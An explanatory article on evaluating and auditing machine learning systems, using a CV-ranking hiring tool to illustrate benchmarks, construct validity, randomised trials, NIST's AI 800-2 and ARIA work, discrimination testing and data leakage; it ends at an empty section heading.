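# Best-practice recommendations for auditing and evaluating machine learning systems

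## Evaluations, audits and the kinds of guidance written for them

Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from data, so reading the code does not reveal how they will behave. People who build, buy or regulate these systems have to test them, and people who rely on someone else's tests need a way to judge their quality. Governments, standards bodies, AI companies and academics have written a large body of advice on both tasks. It covers evaluation, which measures a stated property of a system, and auditing, which examines a system or the organisation behind it against stated criteria. Much of the advice is recent and still changing. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide with a notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which states that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning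 to emerge".

### The main terms, applied to a hiring tool

Suppose a vendor sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants, and an employer uses the ranking to decide whom to interview. The model is the trained network or predictor that turns an application and a job description into a score. The system is the model together with its prompts, tools, safeguards, interface and users. In this example, the system includes the program that extracts text from uploaded files, the screen that shows recruiters only the top 100 names, and the recruiters.

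A machine learning system can fail even when its model is good. For example, if the text extractor in a CV-ranking system scrambles two-column CVs, the people who sent them will rank lower however good the model is. For this reason, Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, divided testing into stages: the model alone, the model integrated with the rest of the software, and the whole system in operation. They found significant research on testing the model alone but little on the later stages.

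A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which evaluators reuse across models. Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions, in October 2026. Scale tested roughly 30 models on it, and the best got about 67% right, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The vendor of the hiring tool might advertise that its model scores 86% on a public benchmark that pairs CVs with job advertisements. The employer can use that figure to compare the model with rivals that took the same test. It can't conclude much about how well the tool would work for its own vacancies, since the items may come from other trades and countries, and the benchmark tested the model without the text extractor or the recruiters.

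So the employer runs its own evaluation on 1,000 past applications, 80 of which its recruiters had rated as strong. The tool draws up a shortlist of 100, which includes 60 of the 80 strong applicants. Recall, the share of strong applicants that the tool finds, is 60/80, or 75%. Precision, the share of the shortlist that is strong, is 60/100, or 60%. An employer that fears missing good people will care more about recall, and one with many unqualified applicants will care more about precision. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide from a group of government AI institutes, uses the choice between recall and precision to show how business aims shape a test. A weakness of the employer's test is that it measures agreement with the firm's past recruiters. If they undervalued some kinds of applicant, a tool that repeats their mistake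 will score well.

An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reasoned judgement for someone who relies on it. One possible criterion is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 US employment guidelines, under which a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate counts as a sign of discrimination. Of the 1,000 applicants, 600 were men and 400 were women, and the shortlist holds 72 men and 28 women. The selection rates are 12% and 7%, a ratio of 0.58. Calculating that ratio is an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit when an auditor checks that the records are complete and come from the version of the tool now in use, hears the employer's reasons, decides whether the tool meets the rule, and signs the conclusion. An employer could be satisfied with the tool's recall and still fail this audit.

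Certification is a formal statement by a certifying body that something conforms to a standard. A vendor of a tool that ranks applicants may hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. Here "management system" means an organisation's policies and procedures, not software. The certifier examines things like who in the company approves changes and how staff record risks. It does not have to test how the tool ranks applicants, so the certificate does not prove that the tool treats women fairly.

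Buyers and regulators hope to get assurance from evaluations and audits, meaning justified confidence among outsiders that a claim about a system is true. Assurance applies to a particular claim, so an audit of a hiring system might give a regulator assurance about selection rates but none about whether the people on the shortlist can do the job. Assurance also depends on who does the evaluation. A vendor's benchmark score for its own system is first-party evidence, while an independent auditor supplies third-party evidence.

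Practitioners do not keep to these definitions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks and "testing run" for the whole exercise, but notes that others call the single set a "benchmark" and the whole exercise an "evaluation". A company that reports six evaluations may therefore have run six benchmarks or six complete studies. The Network's guide calls adjusting prompts and settings until a model shows what it can do "capability elicitation", while NIST's calls it "performance optimisation". In August 2026, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) was still inviting comments on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation. People use "audit" even more loosely, for anything from outside probing by a lone researcher to a formal engagement with a signed opinion. The Center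 for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights organisation, uses the word "spectrum" in the title of its 2025 survey of ways to understand and audit AI systems, and that description seems accurate. Because the terms vary this much, readers have to look at what the evaluator did.

### Where the guidance came from

The oldest strand is government measurement. NIST has run evaluations since the late 1960s, starting with automated fingerprint identification, according to its *SI measurement and evaluation* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the agency's current term for much of what others call AI). Software testing supplied many of the techniques, but they needed adapting because a conventional test compares a program's output with a known right answer, and there is often no such answer for a learned model. Metamorphic testing, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues explain, instead checks a relation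 between outputs. The tester changes something in the input that ought not to matter, such as the typeface of the CV or the applicant's first name for the hiring tool, and sees whether the output changes. Social scientists had separately arrived at nearly the same design by sending employers matched applications that differed only in the name, and early algorithm audits applied the method to software in the 2010s. Templates for documentation followed. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, in which the makers of a dataset write down how they collected it and what it is fit for. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which provide similar documentation for a trained model and report its performance separately for different groups of people.

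### Kinds of guidance

Guidance differs in how strongly it binds and in who writes it. The table runs from the most binding to the least.

| Kind | Usual authors | What it might mean for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislatures and regulators | A city obliges employers to commission a yearly bias audit |
| Certifiable standard | Standards bodies such as ISO | The vendor must show a certifier how it manages risk |
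| Voluntary practice document | Government institutes, industry groups | Advice on choosing and running a benchmark |
| Reporting template | Researchers, AI companies | A form on which the vendor states intended uses and known failures |
| Checklist | Researchers, journals, agencies | Yes-or-no questions for the test team before release |
| Academic proposal | Researchers | A new measure of fairness in rankings |

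More binding guidance tends to be less technically detailed. A statute may require a bias audit without specifying how many applications the auditor needs or how to handle applicants who did not state their sex. Auditors have to look for such details further down the table.

Guidance can also develop into a formal standard. In a pilot project, NIST writes "zero drafts" and works with outside parties to prepare them for submission to standards organisations. NIST (2026) listed two of them in slides presented in March, one on testing and evaluation and one on documenting datasets and models. In its outline of the testing draft, NIST treats testing as one of several evaluation methods and starts from the objectives of the organisation doing the work. A buyer can make a voluntary document binding on a vendor more directly by writing it into their contract.

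Some documents do not fit any one row. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, for example, is voluntary, but it exists to help companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result reflects the model, not a fault in the test), external validity (the result holds in real use) and reproducibility (others can obtain the same result).

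### NIST AI 800-2

The most complete official guide to benchmark testing is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It comes from a centre within NIST that started as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026, according to FedScoop, it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

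NIST released the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. Its stated purpose is to support the validity, transparency and reproducibility of evaluations, and adoption is voluntary. The draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems, whether as developers, deployers or outside testers, but it is also meant for people who read evaluation reports before buying something.

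The draft covers only automated benchmarks, in which software scores the answers. According to Smith's (2026) summary in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, NIST thinks these work best on tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less well on tasks that are subjective, changing or have a human in the loop. By that standard, an automated benchmark could show how well the hiring tool reads employment dates off a CV, but it would be a poor way to find out who would make the best colleague or how recruiters respond to the tool's rankings.

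The draft has three parts and a glossary. The first part covers defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, the second covers implementing and running the evaluation, and the third covers analysing and reporting results. NIST numbers the practices from 1.1, on defining objectives, to 3.3, on qualifying claims. The draft records some of what good evaluators already do, but it also proposes practices that are not yet established. NIST marks some of the advice as emerging, including the release of full transcripts, and it asked commenters which practices were established.

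NIST focuses on capability, meaning what a model can do, but notes that many of the practices also apply to properties such as robustness. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objected to this scope and argued that reliability should be an objective in its own right. The researchers had put 14 models through more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy had risen steadily while overall reliability had barely improved. Of two systems that each succeed 70% of the time, one may fail on the same identifiable tasks every time, which its users can plan around, while the other fails on different tasks in each run. The researchers call their findings preliminary and note that they used few benchmarks, but this distinction doesn't depend on the exact numbers. It would matter, for example, to a job applicant whose rank changes each time a recruiter runs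 the system.

No final version seems to have appeared. The July 2026 guide from the International Network still cites the January text as an initial public draft, and NIST's list of the centre's news showed no final release in early December 2026. That list also omits the January draft, so it is weak evidence that no final version exists. The January text has two companion documents, AI 800-3 on statistical models for evaluations and AI 800-4 on monitoring systems after deployment.

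The centre also has policy aims. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its duties include developing guidelines, helping industry to write voluntary standards, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". These aims are a reason not to treat the preference for voluntary guidance as a purely technical judgement, though they have no bearing on whether the centre's advice about sampling or scoring is correct.

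### The International Network's guide

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They met in San Diego in December 2025, and in February 2026 they published a list of agreed practices and open questions, described in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The full guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, followed in July 2026, when the Network met in Seoul. It is the Network's first best-practice document, according to the UK AI Security Institute's announcement, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

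The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its guide for third-party evaluators, particularly new ones, who will probably start with automated tests and often have little money. The network assumes that they will use existing evaluations. It acknowledges building on AI 800-2, and the guide's headings closely follow the first two parts of that NIST draft, from defining objectives through to debugging. The guide gives more specific advice on elicitation but has no section to match NIST's third part. The American centre wrote the NIST draft and belongs to the network, and NIST said in February that the members' consensus reflected many of the centre's own efforts. Agreement between the two documents is therefore not independent evidence that the advice works, though it does show that ten governments were willing to endorse it.

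The guide does not cover how to build an evaluation or interpret the results. It also excludes red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weak points), tests of agents that use tools over many steps, and expert assessment of specialised professional work. Propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to do something rather than whether it can, are excluded too, as is the emerging field of open-world evaluations, which the Network leaves to other authors. For the hiring tool, the guide applies directly to little beyond the vendor's benchmark score, because the employer's test on its own applications required building a new test set, and the discrimination audit and the management certificate are different kinds of work.

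Members have begun to fill some of the gaps. The Singapore AI Safety Institute published a separate piece on testing whole systems rather than models, and UK AISI expects the Network's next guidance to focus particularly on agents. The Network's guide also leaves out human uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system adds to what people could do with, say, an internet search. The American centre has since taken these up on its own. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft, NIST SP 2400-801, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

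## Deciding what to measure and choosing the kind of test

The guidance recommends that evaluators first name the decision the result will inform, then define what to measure, justify the tasks and the scoring, and only then see whether an existing benchmark fits. An evaluator who starts with a well-known benchmark and decides afterwards what the score means can easily answer the wrong question. NIST AI 800-2 follows the recommended order, covering objectives in Practice 1.1 and benchmark selection in Practice 1.2. The framework that *Evaluation Cards* (2026) derived from seven earlier ones also lists goals and context before the construct, the concept a test is meant to measure.

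### From a decision to a measure

The employer in the hiring example might want the tool to cut 1,000 applications to 100 and have nobody read the rest, or it might want the tool to rank the applications for recruiters who will read all of them. In the first case, a strong applicant whom the tool misses loses the job, so the employer needs to know how often that happens and to whom. In the second, a poor ranking mostly wastes the recruiters' time. A recall of 75% could therefore be a good reason to reject the first use and accept the second.

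The decision also affects how much testing is worth paying for. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) gives the example of a model that both screens job applicants and drafts emails, where only the screening may warrant an independent evaluation. For some uses, the developer's own tests or proof of compliance with existing sector rules can be enough.

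The employer next needs to define the construct, the quality the tool is supposed to measure. Here it is applicant strength, which nobody can observe directly. The employer could break it into three parts: holding the required qualifications, having done similar work before, and going on to do this job well. A CV is decent evidence of the first two. For the third, the employer would need something like later performance reviews, which it doesn't have for the people it turned away. The past recruiters' ratings that it treated as the correct answers don't separate the three parts.

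*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a chain in which a task stands in for a phenomenon (the paper's word for the construct), a metric scores the task, and someone makes a claim based on the score. It recommends that benchmark makers define the phenomenon precisely, state what the definition leaves out, and measure any sub-abilities separately. Where experts disagree about a term, it suggests at least saying what the term excludes, for instance that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. It also recommends that makers use the definition to justify their choice of task and metric.

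### Grade-school arithmetic as a test of reasoning

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Psychologists developed formal checks for it in the 1950s, for traits such as personality that nobody can verify directly. One check is whether the test's items cover all the important aspects of the thing being measured (content validity). Another is whether scores predict later performance (predictive validity). Two more are whether scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same thing (convergent validity) but not with scores on tests of different things (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the last two checks to 56 AI benchmarks. Discriminant validity is probably hard to show for language models, since a stronger model tends to do better on almost everything.

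External validity is the degree to which a result holds in real use. A test can have one kind of validity without the other. For example, an exam may measure mental arithmetic well but be a poor guide to how an accountant works with a spreadsheet.

GSM8K, a benchmark that OpenAI researchers released in 2021, shows how both ideas apply. It consists of grade-school word problems similar to this one: A baker makes 48 rolls, sells half in the morning and a third of the remainder in the afternoon. How many are left? The scoring software checks whether the model's final number exactly matches the correct answer, in this case 16. Its makers presented GSM8K as a way to probe the informal reasoning ability of language models, and Bean and colleagues used it to demonstrate their checklist.

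To get 16, a model has to understand the story, work out which operations to apply and in what order, do the arithmetic, and give the answer in the expected form. Only the second step is reasoning in a narrow sense. Suppose a model does each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent. It will score about 81% (0.95 to the fourth power), so someone who reads the score as a measure of reasoning will underestimate that ability by 14 points.

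The benchmark's makers were aware of part of this problem. They named reading comprehension and logical reasoning as the sources of difficulty, and they gave their own model a calculator to reduce the effect of arithmetic errors on its score. But the calculator was part of their testing set-up, so another team might test without one and get scores that are not comparable. Bean and colleagues suggest building the fix into the benchmark by having the model answer with an expression, here 48 − 24 − 24/3, which the scoring software calculates. To separate reading from reasoning, they suggest annotating each problem with how much of each skill it requires.

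A score can also overstate a model's reasoning if the model has memorised the answers. Models do significantly worse on newly written questions like those in GSM8K, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination (the items or their answers were in the training data). Rewording the questions or keeping some items private would help detect this. GSM8K's makers also published no analysis of models' errors. Other researchers later sorted the errors into types, which helped guide improvements in models.

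The reviewers found GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions. They were less satisfied with its use as a measure of logical reasoning. That seems right, and it shows that validity is more a property of the claim made about a score than of the benchmark itself.

External validity depends on the intended use. Suppose a school wants a homework tutor. Its pupils will mistype questions and leave out figures, and they need explanations at their own level. A good tutor would also notice when a problem cannot be solved as typed. GSM8K only checks whether the final number is correct, so a model could score 95% and be bad at all of these tasks. The school would learn more from having teachers grade the model's replies to 200 questions from its own pupils. Even within mathematics, results may not transfer. Bean and colleagues point out that the American AIME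 competition bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a model's AIME score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

The same paper reports a review of benchmarks for language models. The team started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024 (from 2020 for the language conferences). A keyword search left 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened out articles that were clearly off the subject, which left 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. One reviewer per article coded it on 21 questions about its definitions, tasks, metrics and claims.

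| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared it with benchmarks of similar phenomena | 35.2% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some items at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
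| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The first figure makes benchmarks look better defined than they are. Reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that experts widely agree on. The second figure is probably too high as well, since the reviewers counted it as evidence when authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. On sampling, 12.3% of benchmarks chose all their items because they were readily available, and another 27.0% chose some that way. Exact matching against a right answer was by far the most common metric, and 81.3% of benchmarks used it at least in part.

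These percentages are approximate. Only 46 articles had two reviewers, whose agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The screening model reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 84% on a check of 50 articles, so it probably discarded some that belonged in the sample. The review also omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some of the most influential. Still, correcting any plausible coding errors would not raise the 16% figure to a majority.

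Bean and colleagues drew eight recommendations from the review:

1. Define the phenomenon.
2. Measure that phenomenon and nothing else.
3. Build a representative set of items.
4. Acknowledge the limits of any reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination.
6. Compare models with statistical methods.
7. Analyse the errors.
8. Justify the benchmark's construct validity.

About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a structured format such as JSON, which some models have difficulty producing, so a model can fail because of the format on a question it could otherwise answer. The reviewers suggest testing formatting separately and allowing retries. They do not expect any benchmark to meet every item on the checklist, and they ask benchmark makers to publish it as an appendix with a reason for each item skipped. The recommendations come from expert judgement about what went wrong in the reviewed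 articles. The review did not test whether benchmarks that follow them predict real performance any better, though most of the advice is long-established practice in psychological testing.

### When an existing benchmark will do

An evaluator who has defined what to measure can check a published benchmark against that definition. For the vendor's 86% on matching CVs to advertisements, this would take an afternoon. The employer could read 50 of the items and count how many resemble its own vacancies. If only ten do, it could ask the vendor for the score on items of that kind. It should also ask who wrote the answer key and whether the model could have been trained on the items.

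A benchmark can become saturated as it ages, meaning that the leading models all score near the top and it no longer separates them. If a benchmark has 1,000 items and the answer key is wrong on 20 of them, a model that never makes a mistake will score 98%. A model that scores 99% has reproduced at least some of the wrong answers, which is a reason to suspect contamination. A buyer can learn nothing from a half-point gap between two models in this range. DualChem still has room to show differences, since the best model got about two-thirds of the questions right in October 2026. A saturated benchmark can still help detect problems, such as an update that has damaged an ability the model used to have.

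Benchmarks become saturated partly because they are popular. Bean and colleagues note that when many teams work to improve on the same test, they end up selecting methods that suit that test. This happens even if every developer acts in good faith. A buyer who picks the most famous benchmark therefore gets the one that developers have worked hardest to do well on.

Benchmarks are unsuitable for some questions. They can't show whether recruiters will overrule a bad ranking, or whether good applicants will stop applying once they hear about the tool. To find out, someone has to observe people using the system. NIST acknowledges in its announcement of AI 800-2 that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives", and recommends them especially to organisations short of time, expertise or money. NIST (2024) went further in the plan for an earlier pilot study with users. It called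 tests against a "ground truth" irrelevant for measuring the accuracy of language models and unable to assess harms, because people use these models for so many purposes and in so many contexts. This is right about harms that depend on what people do with an answer, but too strong as a general statement, since some questions, such as how many rolls are left in the bakery, do have a ground truth.

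### Human baselines and randomised trials

The simplest way to compare a system with people is to give them the same test. A score of 75% means little until the reader knows what a competent person would score. Suppose a second recruiter reviews the employer's 1,000 applications without seeing the first ratings and shortlists 100. If that list includes 56 of the 80 strong applicants, the recruiter's recall is 70%, and the tool agrees with the firm's ratings slightly better than a colleague does. If it includes 76, the recruiter's recall is 95%, and the tool does much worse than a colleague.

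NIST lists baselines among its open questions in AI measurement because many evaluations lack a relevant human comparison. Choosing a relevant comparison is difficult. A baseline from students paid by the item will make a model look better than one from experienced recruiters given an afternoon. The evaluator has to decide who the people are, how long they get and which tools they may use, and should base all three choices on the decision the evaluation is meant to inform. If an employer would otherwise have its own recruiters do the work, those recruiters are the right comparison.

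A baseline compares the model with a person working alone. Employers more often want to know whether recruiters do better with the tool than without it. A randomised controlled trial can answer that by randomly assigning people to work with or without the tool and comparing the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for such trials, adapted from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. Many are standard for any trial, but some deal with problems that are particularly serious with AI.

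Under Guideline 12, researchers should measure participants' expertise and familiarity with AI beforehand and randomise within each category. Experienced recruiters may gain less from the tool than beginners, and people who already use chatbots well may gain more, so the comparison is less reliable if chance puts most of the experienced people in one group. For trials with fewer than 500 people, researchers should randomise in blocks, for instance by taking experienced recruiters four at a time and assigning two to each group.

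Guideline 13 is to track who actually used the AI. A control group that is supposed to work unaided often won't, because anyone can open a chatbot in another window. Suppose 80% of the recruiters who get the tool use it, and 10% of the control group secretly use something equivalent. The first group makes the right decision in 66% of cases and the second in 59%. The main result should be the intention-to-treat estimate, which is the difference between the groups as assigned, here 7 percentage points. It measures the effect of offering the tool. As a secondary check, researchers can estimate the effect on people who use the tool if and only if they are given it. They divide the 7 points by the difference in use, 0.80 − 0.10, and get 10 points. This second estimate assumes that group assignment affects decisions only through use of the AI. It would be wrong if, say, recruiters in the first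 group tried harder because they felt watched.

Under guideline 14, the two groups should have the same interface apart from the AI. If the tool shows each CV next to the job description on a clean screen, and the control group has a folder of PDFs, the measured effect of the AI will include the benefits of the screen. The guidelines recommend giving the control group a placeholder version of the tool with the AI features switched off.

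A trial of this kind is slow and expensive, and its result covers only one version of one system with one group of users. The vendor may have replaced the model before the results are out. The guidelines' authors also acknowledge that nobody has piloted them or checked whether following them improves research. They offer no reduced version for smaller teams because, they say, the guidelines depend on each other and strength in one does not make up for a gap in another. That seems too strict. A small trial that randomises properly and tracks use, but lacks the resources to analyse subgroups, will still usually give an employer better evidence than a comparison of results before and after it bought the tool.

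### NIST's ARIA pilot

ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) is a NIST programme that tests whole applications, partly by watching people use them. Five organisations submitted seven applications to its pilot, according to NIST's *Search Publications* listing. Each application had to do at least one of three tasks: discuss a television series without giving away the plot, plan a meal that fits someone's diet, or help plan a trip using correct facts. These tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious problems. Plot spoilers, for instance, represented personal data and dangerous information that a system should withhold.

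NIST tested the applications at three levels. In model testing, staff sent a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people chatted with it as ordinary users until they felt they had what they needed, then filled in a questionnaire. Seven annotators assessed 508 of the resulting dialogues. NIST combined their judgements with the testers' answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. NIST (2025) published these examples in its report on the pilot:

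| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trip planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing one application with another, since each did a different task. But the three levels often give different results for the same application. Application A looks almost free of risk on the fixed prompts and noticeably worse once people are involved, while Application C's worst score, by a wide margin, came from the fixed prompts. For all three applications, the overall score equals the highest of the three levels, so the method in effect reports the worst result.

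The questionnaire answers for application B are the best argument for field testing. Users reported no spoilers, which gave a risk score of 0 on that question, but they rated its information poorly for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, with a risk score of 5 on each. The application may have avoided spoilers partly by telling users too little, and it would have scored perfectly on a test that checked only for spoilers.

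The pilot can't show which level of testing is most accurate. Model testing used only three to eight prompts per task, the scores have no margins of error, and users' opinions count towards two of the levels but not the third. NIST also decided which questions related to which construct after it had collected the data, although it recommends the reverse order elsewhere and intends to decide this at the design stage in future. The results do show that a fixed set of prompts can mislead in either direction.

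### Monitoring after release

Even a good field test describes the system only at the time of the test. Vendors update models, employers advertise new kinds of job, and applicants learn to write CVs that suit the software. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* lists four points at which a system can be verified: the model before release, a product built on it, its deployment in a particular setting, and the system in use. The paper argues that checks should continue after deployment, drawing on incidents and real-world use, because a one-off check becomes outdated.

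Monitoring the hiring tool could take little work. In the employer's test, the tool rejected 900 applicants, of whom 20 were strong. If a recruiter reads 50 rejected applications chosen at random from each similar round, they should find about one strong applicant on average. Finding five would be a good reason to stop and investigate. The employer has to plan for this before launch because it needs to keep the rejected applications and have a record of the usual share of strong applicants among them.

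Apart from AI 800-4, its companion document on monitoring, NIST's work on the subject is still at an early stage. More than 400 people attended its workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring, collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents as areas for future work. NIST also wants to clarify the responsibilities of model developers, the organisations that deploy their models, and users. Unclear responsibilities are a practical problem for the employer, which would notice a change in its shortlists but may have no way of knowing that the vendor had changed the model.

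### Building a tailored assessment: the TEVV-Athlon

An organisation that follows all this advice has a benchmark, a user test, perhaps a trial, and a monitoring plan, and needs a way to combine them. NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework, on which it took comments from August to October 2026, is meant to provide one for any system from a simple statistical model to an agent. NIST describes an assessment made up of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The name suggests an athletics competition such as the decathlon, where no single event decides the winner.

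*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the method's four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". For the hiring tool, they might go as follows.

In the first stage, the employer states its objectives and designs the evaluation around them. It wants to save recruiters' time without losing strong applicants, and to stay within discrimination law. Recruiters, lawyers and the technical team should have a say, since each will think of different ways the tool could fail.

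In the second stage, the employer decides what to measure for each objective and how to measure it. To check that the tool works "without losing strong applicants", the employer will measure its recall on past applications, with a second recruiter's shortlist as the baseline. The employer will also compare selection rates for men and women, and send in pairs of applications that differ only in the name, to check legal compliance. Finally, the employer plans a small trial with its own recruiters to see whether the tool saves time.

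In the third stage, the employer runs the tests and records the data. In the fourth, it interprets the results together and questions them. For example, the tool may have good recall on past applications, while the trial shows that recruiters spend the time they saved checking its rankings. The employer then has to decide whether the tool is worth having, and it can't rely on a total score to do so.

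Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, approves of the draft having no standard list of tests. In his experience, organisations get very good at proving that they completed an assessment and lose track of whether it addressed the right risk. The draft cites Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target can stop being a good measure, and recommends several complementary methods, including real-world tests. Before relying on a result, Marks would ask what the organisation wanted to learn, why it chose these measurements, which assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what it did not test.

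This flexibility has drawbacks that he plays down. A buyer can't compare results from two vendors who each run a tailored assessment, and a vendor that sets its own objectives can choose ones it expects to meet. The framework therefore suits an organisation that wants to know the truth about its own system. A buyer who has only a vendor's report still needs some tests in common across vendors, even though benchmarks have faults.

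### Should technical guidance cover discrimination?

The sharpest criticism of NIST AI 800-2 also concerns objectives. In March 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil rights and civil society groups sent NIST a joint response, NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). They praised NIST's effort to make evaluations more rigorous, but objected that the draft gives too little guidance on testing for discrimination. They argue that even a well-executed evaluation can miss the most important harms if civil rights are not among its objectives.

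The Alliance had tried out the draft by testing whether several language models showed racial bias or steering (directing buyers towards or away from neighbourhoods according to race) when asked to recommend houses. It concluded that the decisions with the highest stakes came in the first part of the guidance, on what to measure and why. It also found that existing benchmarks were not designed to detect this kind of discrimination. Staff who checked the raw data by hand found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. The letter gives no figures for how much bias the models showed, so it is better evidence about the guidance than about the models.

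The groups want Practice 1.1 to cover two kinds of discrimination wherever a system is used in a high-stakes field such as housing, lending or employment. Disparate treatment means different outputs for identical inputs from members of different protected groups. Disparate impact means unequal outcomes across groups, even if the system treats identical inputs alike. Under Practice 1.2, evaluators would have to document whether their chosen benchmark can detect such differences. The groups also want monitoring after deployment, legal and compliance staff to help set objectives, and advice on what to do when an evaluation finds harm.

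The narrow scope is defensible. NIST expects to publish further guidelines on other types of evaluation. Advice on running a benchmark is much the same for chemistry and lending, whereas the legal tests for discrimination vary between countries and sectors. A document that tried to settle them all would take much longer to finish and need constant revision. The letter also includes requests for "requirements", which NIST could not impose through this guidance because it is voluntary.

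This defence works well for the parts of the draft on running tests and reporting results. It is weaker for the part on objectives, where a sentence telling evaluators in regulated fields to consider discrimination would take almost no effort to add. The two kinds of discrimination also need different methods of measurement. An automated benchmark is very well suited to measuring disparate treatment, because software can send matched applications in bulk. Disparate impact depends on who applies and on what recruiters do with the ranking, so the employer can measure it only with records from its own use of the tool. The request about disparate treatment therefore belongs in AI 800-2 as it stands, while the one about disparate impact fits better in guidance on field testing and monitoring.

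## Running the test so that the score reflects the system

The oldest rule for testing a machine learning model is to use data that was not used to build it. A model can memorise its training examples, so a high score on them is poor evidence of how it will handle new ones. Developers therefore hold out part of their data before training and use it only for the final test.

Leakage occurs when information from the held-out data reaches the model, usually by accident. It makes the model look better than it is. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reported in 2023 that leakage had affected published results in 17 scientific fields. In the employer's test, the hiring tool found 60 of 80 strong applicants, a recall of 75%. Suppose the vendor had trained it partly on the employer's older applications. If 20 of the 80 had applied before, the training data may include nearly the same CVs, along with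 the recruiters' ratings of them. If the tool found all 20, it found only 40 of the other 60, so its recall on new people would be 67%. To prevent this, the developer has to split the data by person rather than by application.

Dates can cause leakage too. If the firm trains the tool on applications from 2025 and tests it on applications from 2024, the tool has information about what the firm came to value later, which it would never have in real use. Sometimes a column reveals the answer, such as a "references checked" field that recruiters fill in only for people they already want to interview. The tool would score very well on past records and much worse on new applications, where the field is empty.

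The rule is harder to keep with language models because developers train them on much of the public internet, which includes many benchmarks, and outsiders can rarely search the training data for test items. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce this contamination. NIST's AITE programme tests models on blind data, starting with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But outsiders can't check private items for mistakes.

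METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, advises evaluators who suspect contamination to collect specific evidence of memorisation before dropping tasks on which a model does surprisingly well. Such evidence includes long verbatim quotations from a published solution, or a finished program written in one attempt on a task that normally takes several rounds of debugging. Removing high-scoring tasks without such evidence could hide an ability that the model has.

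### The protocol and the pilot

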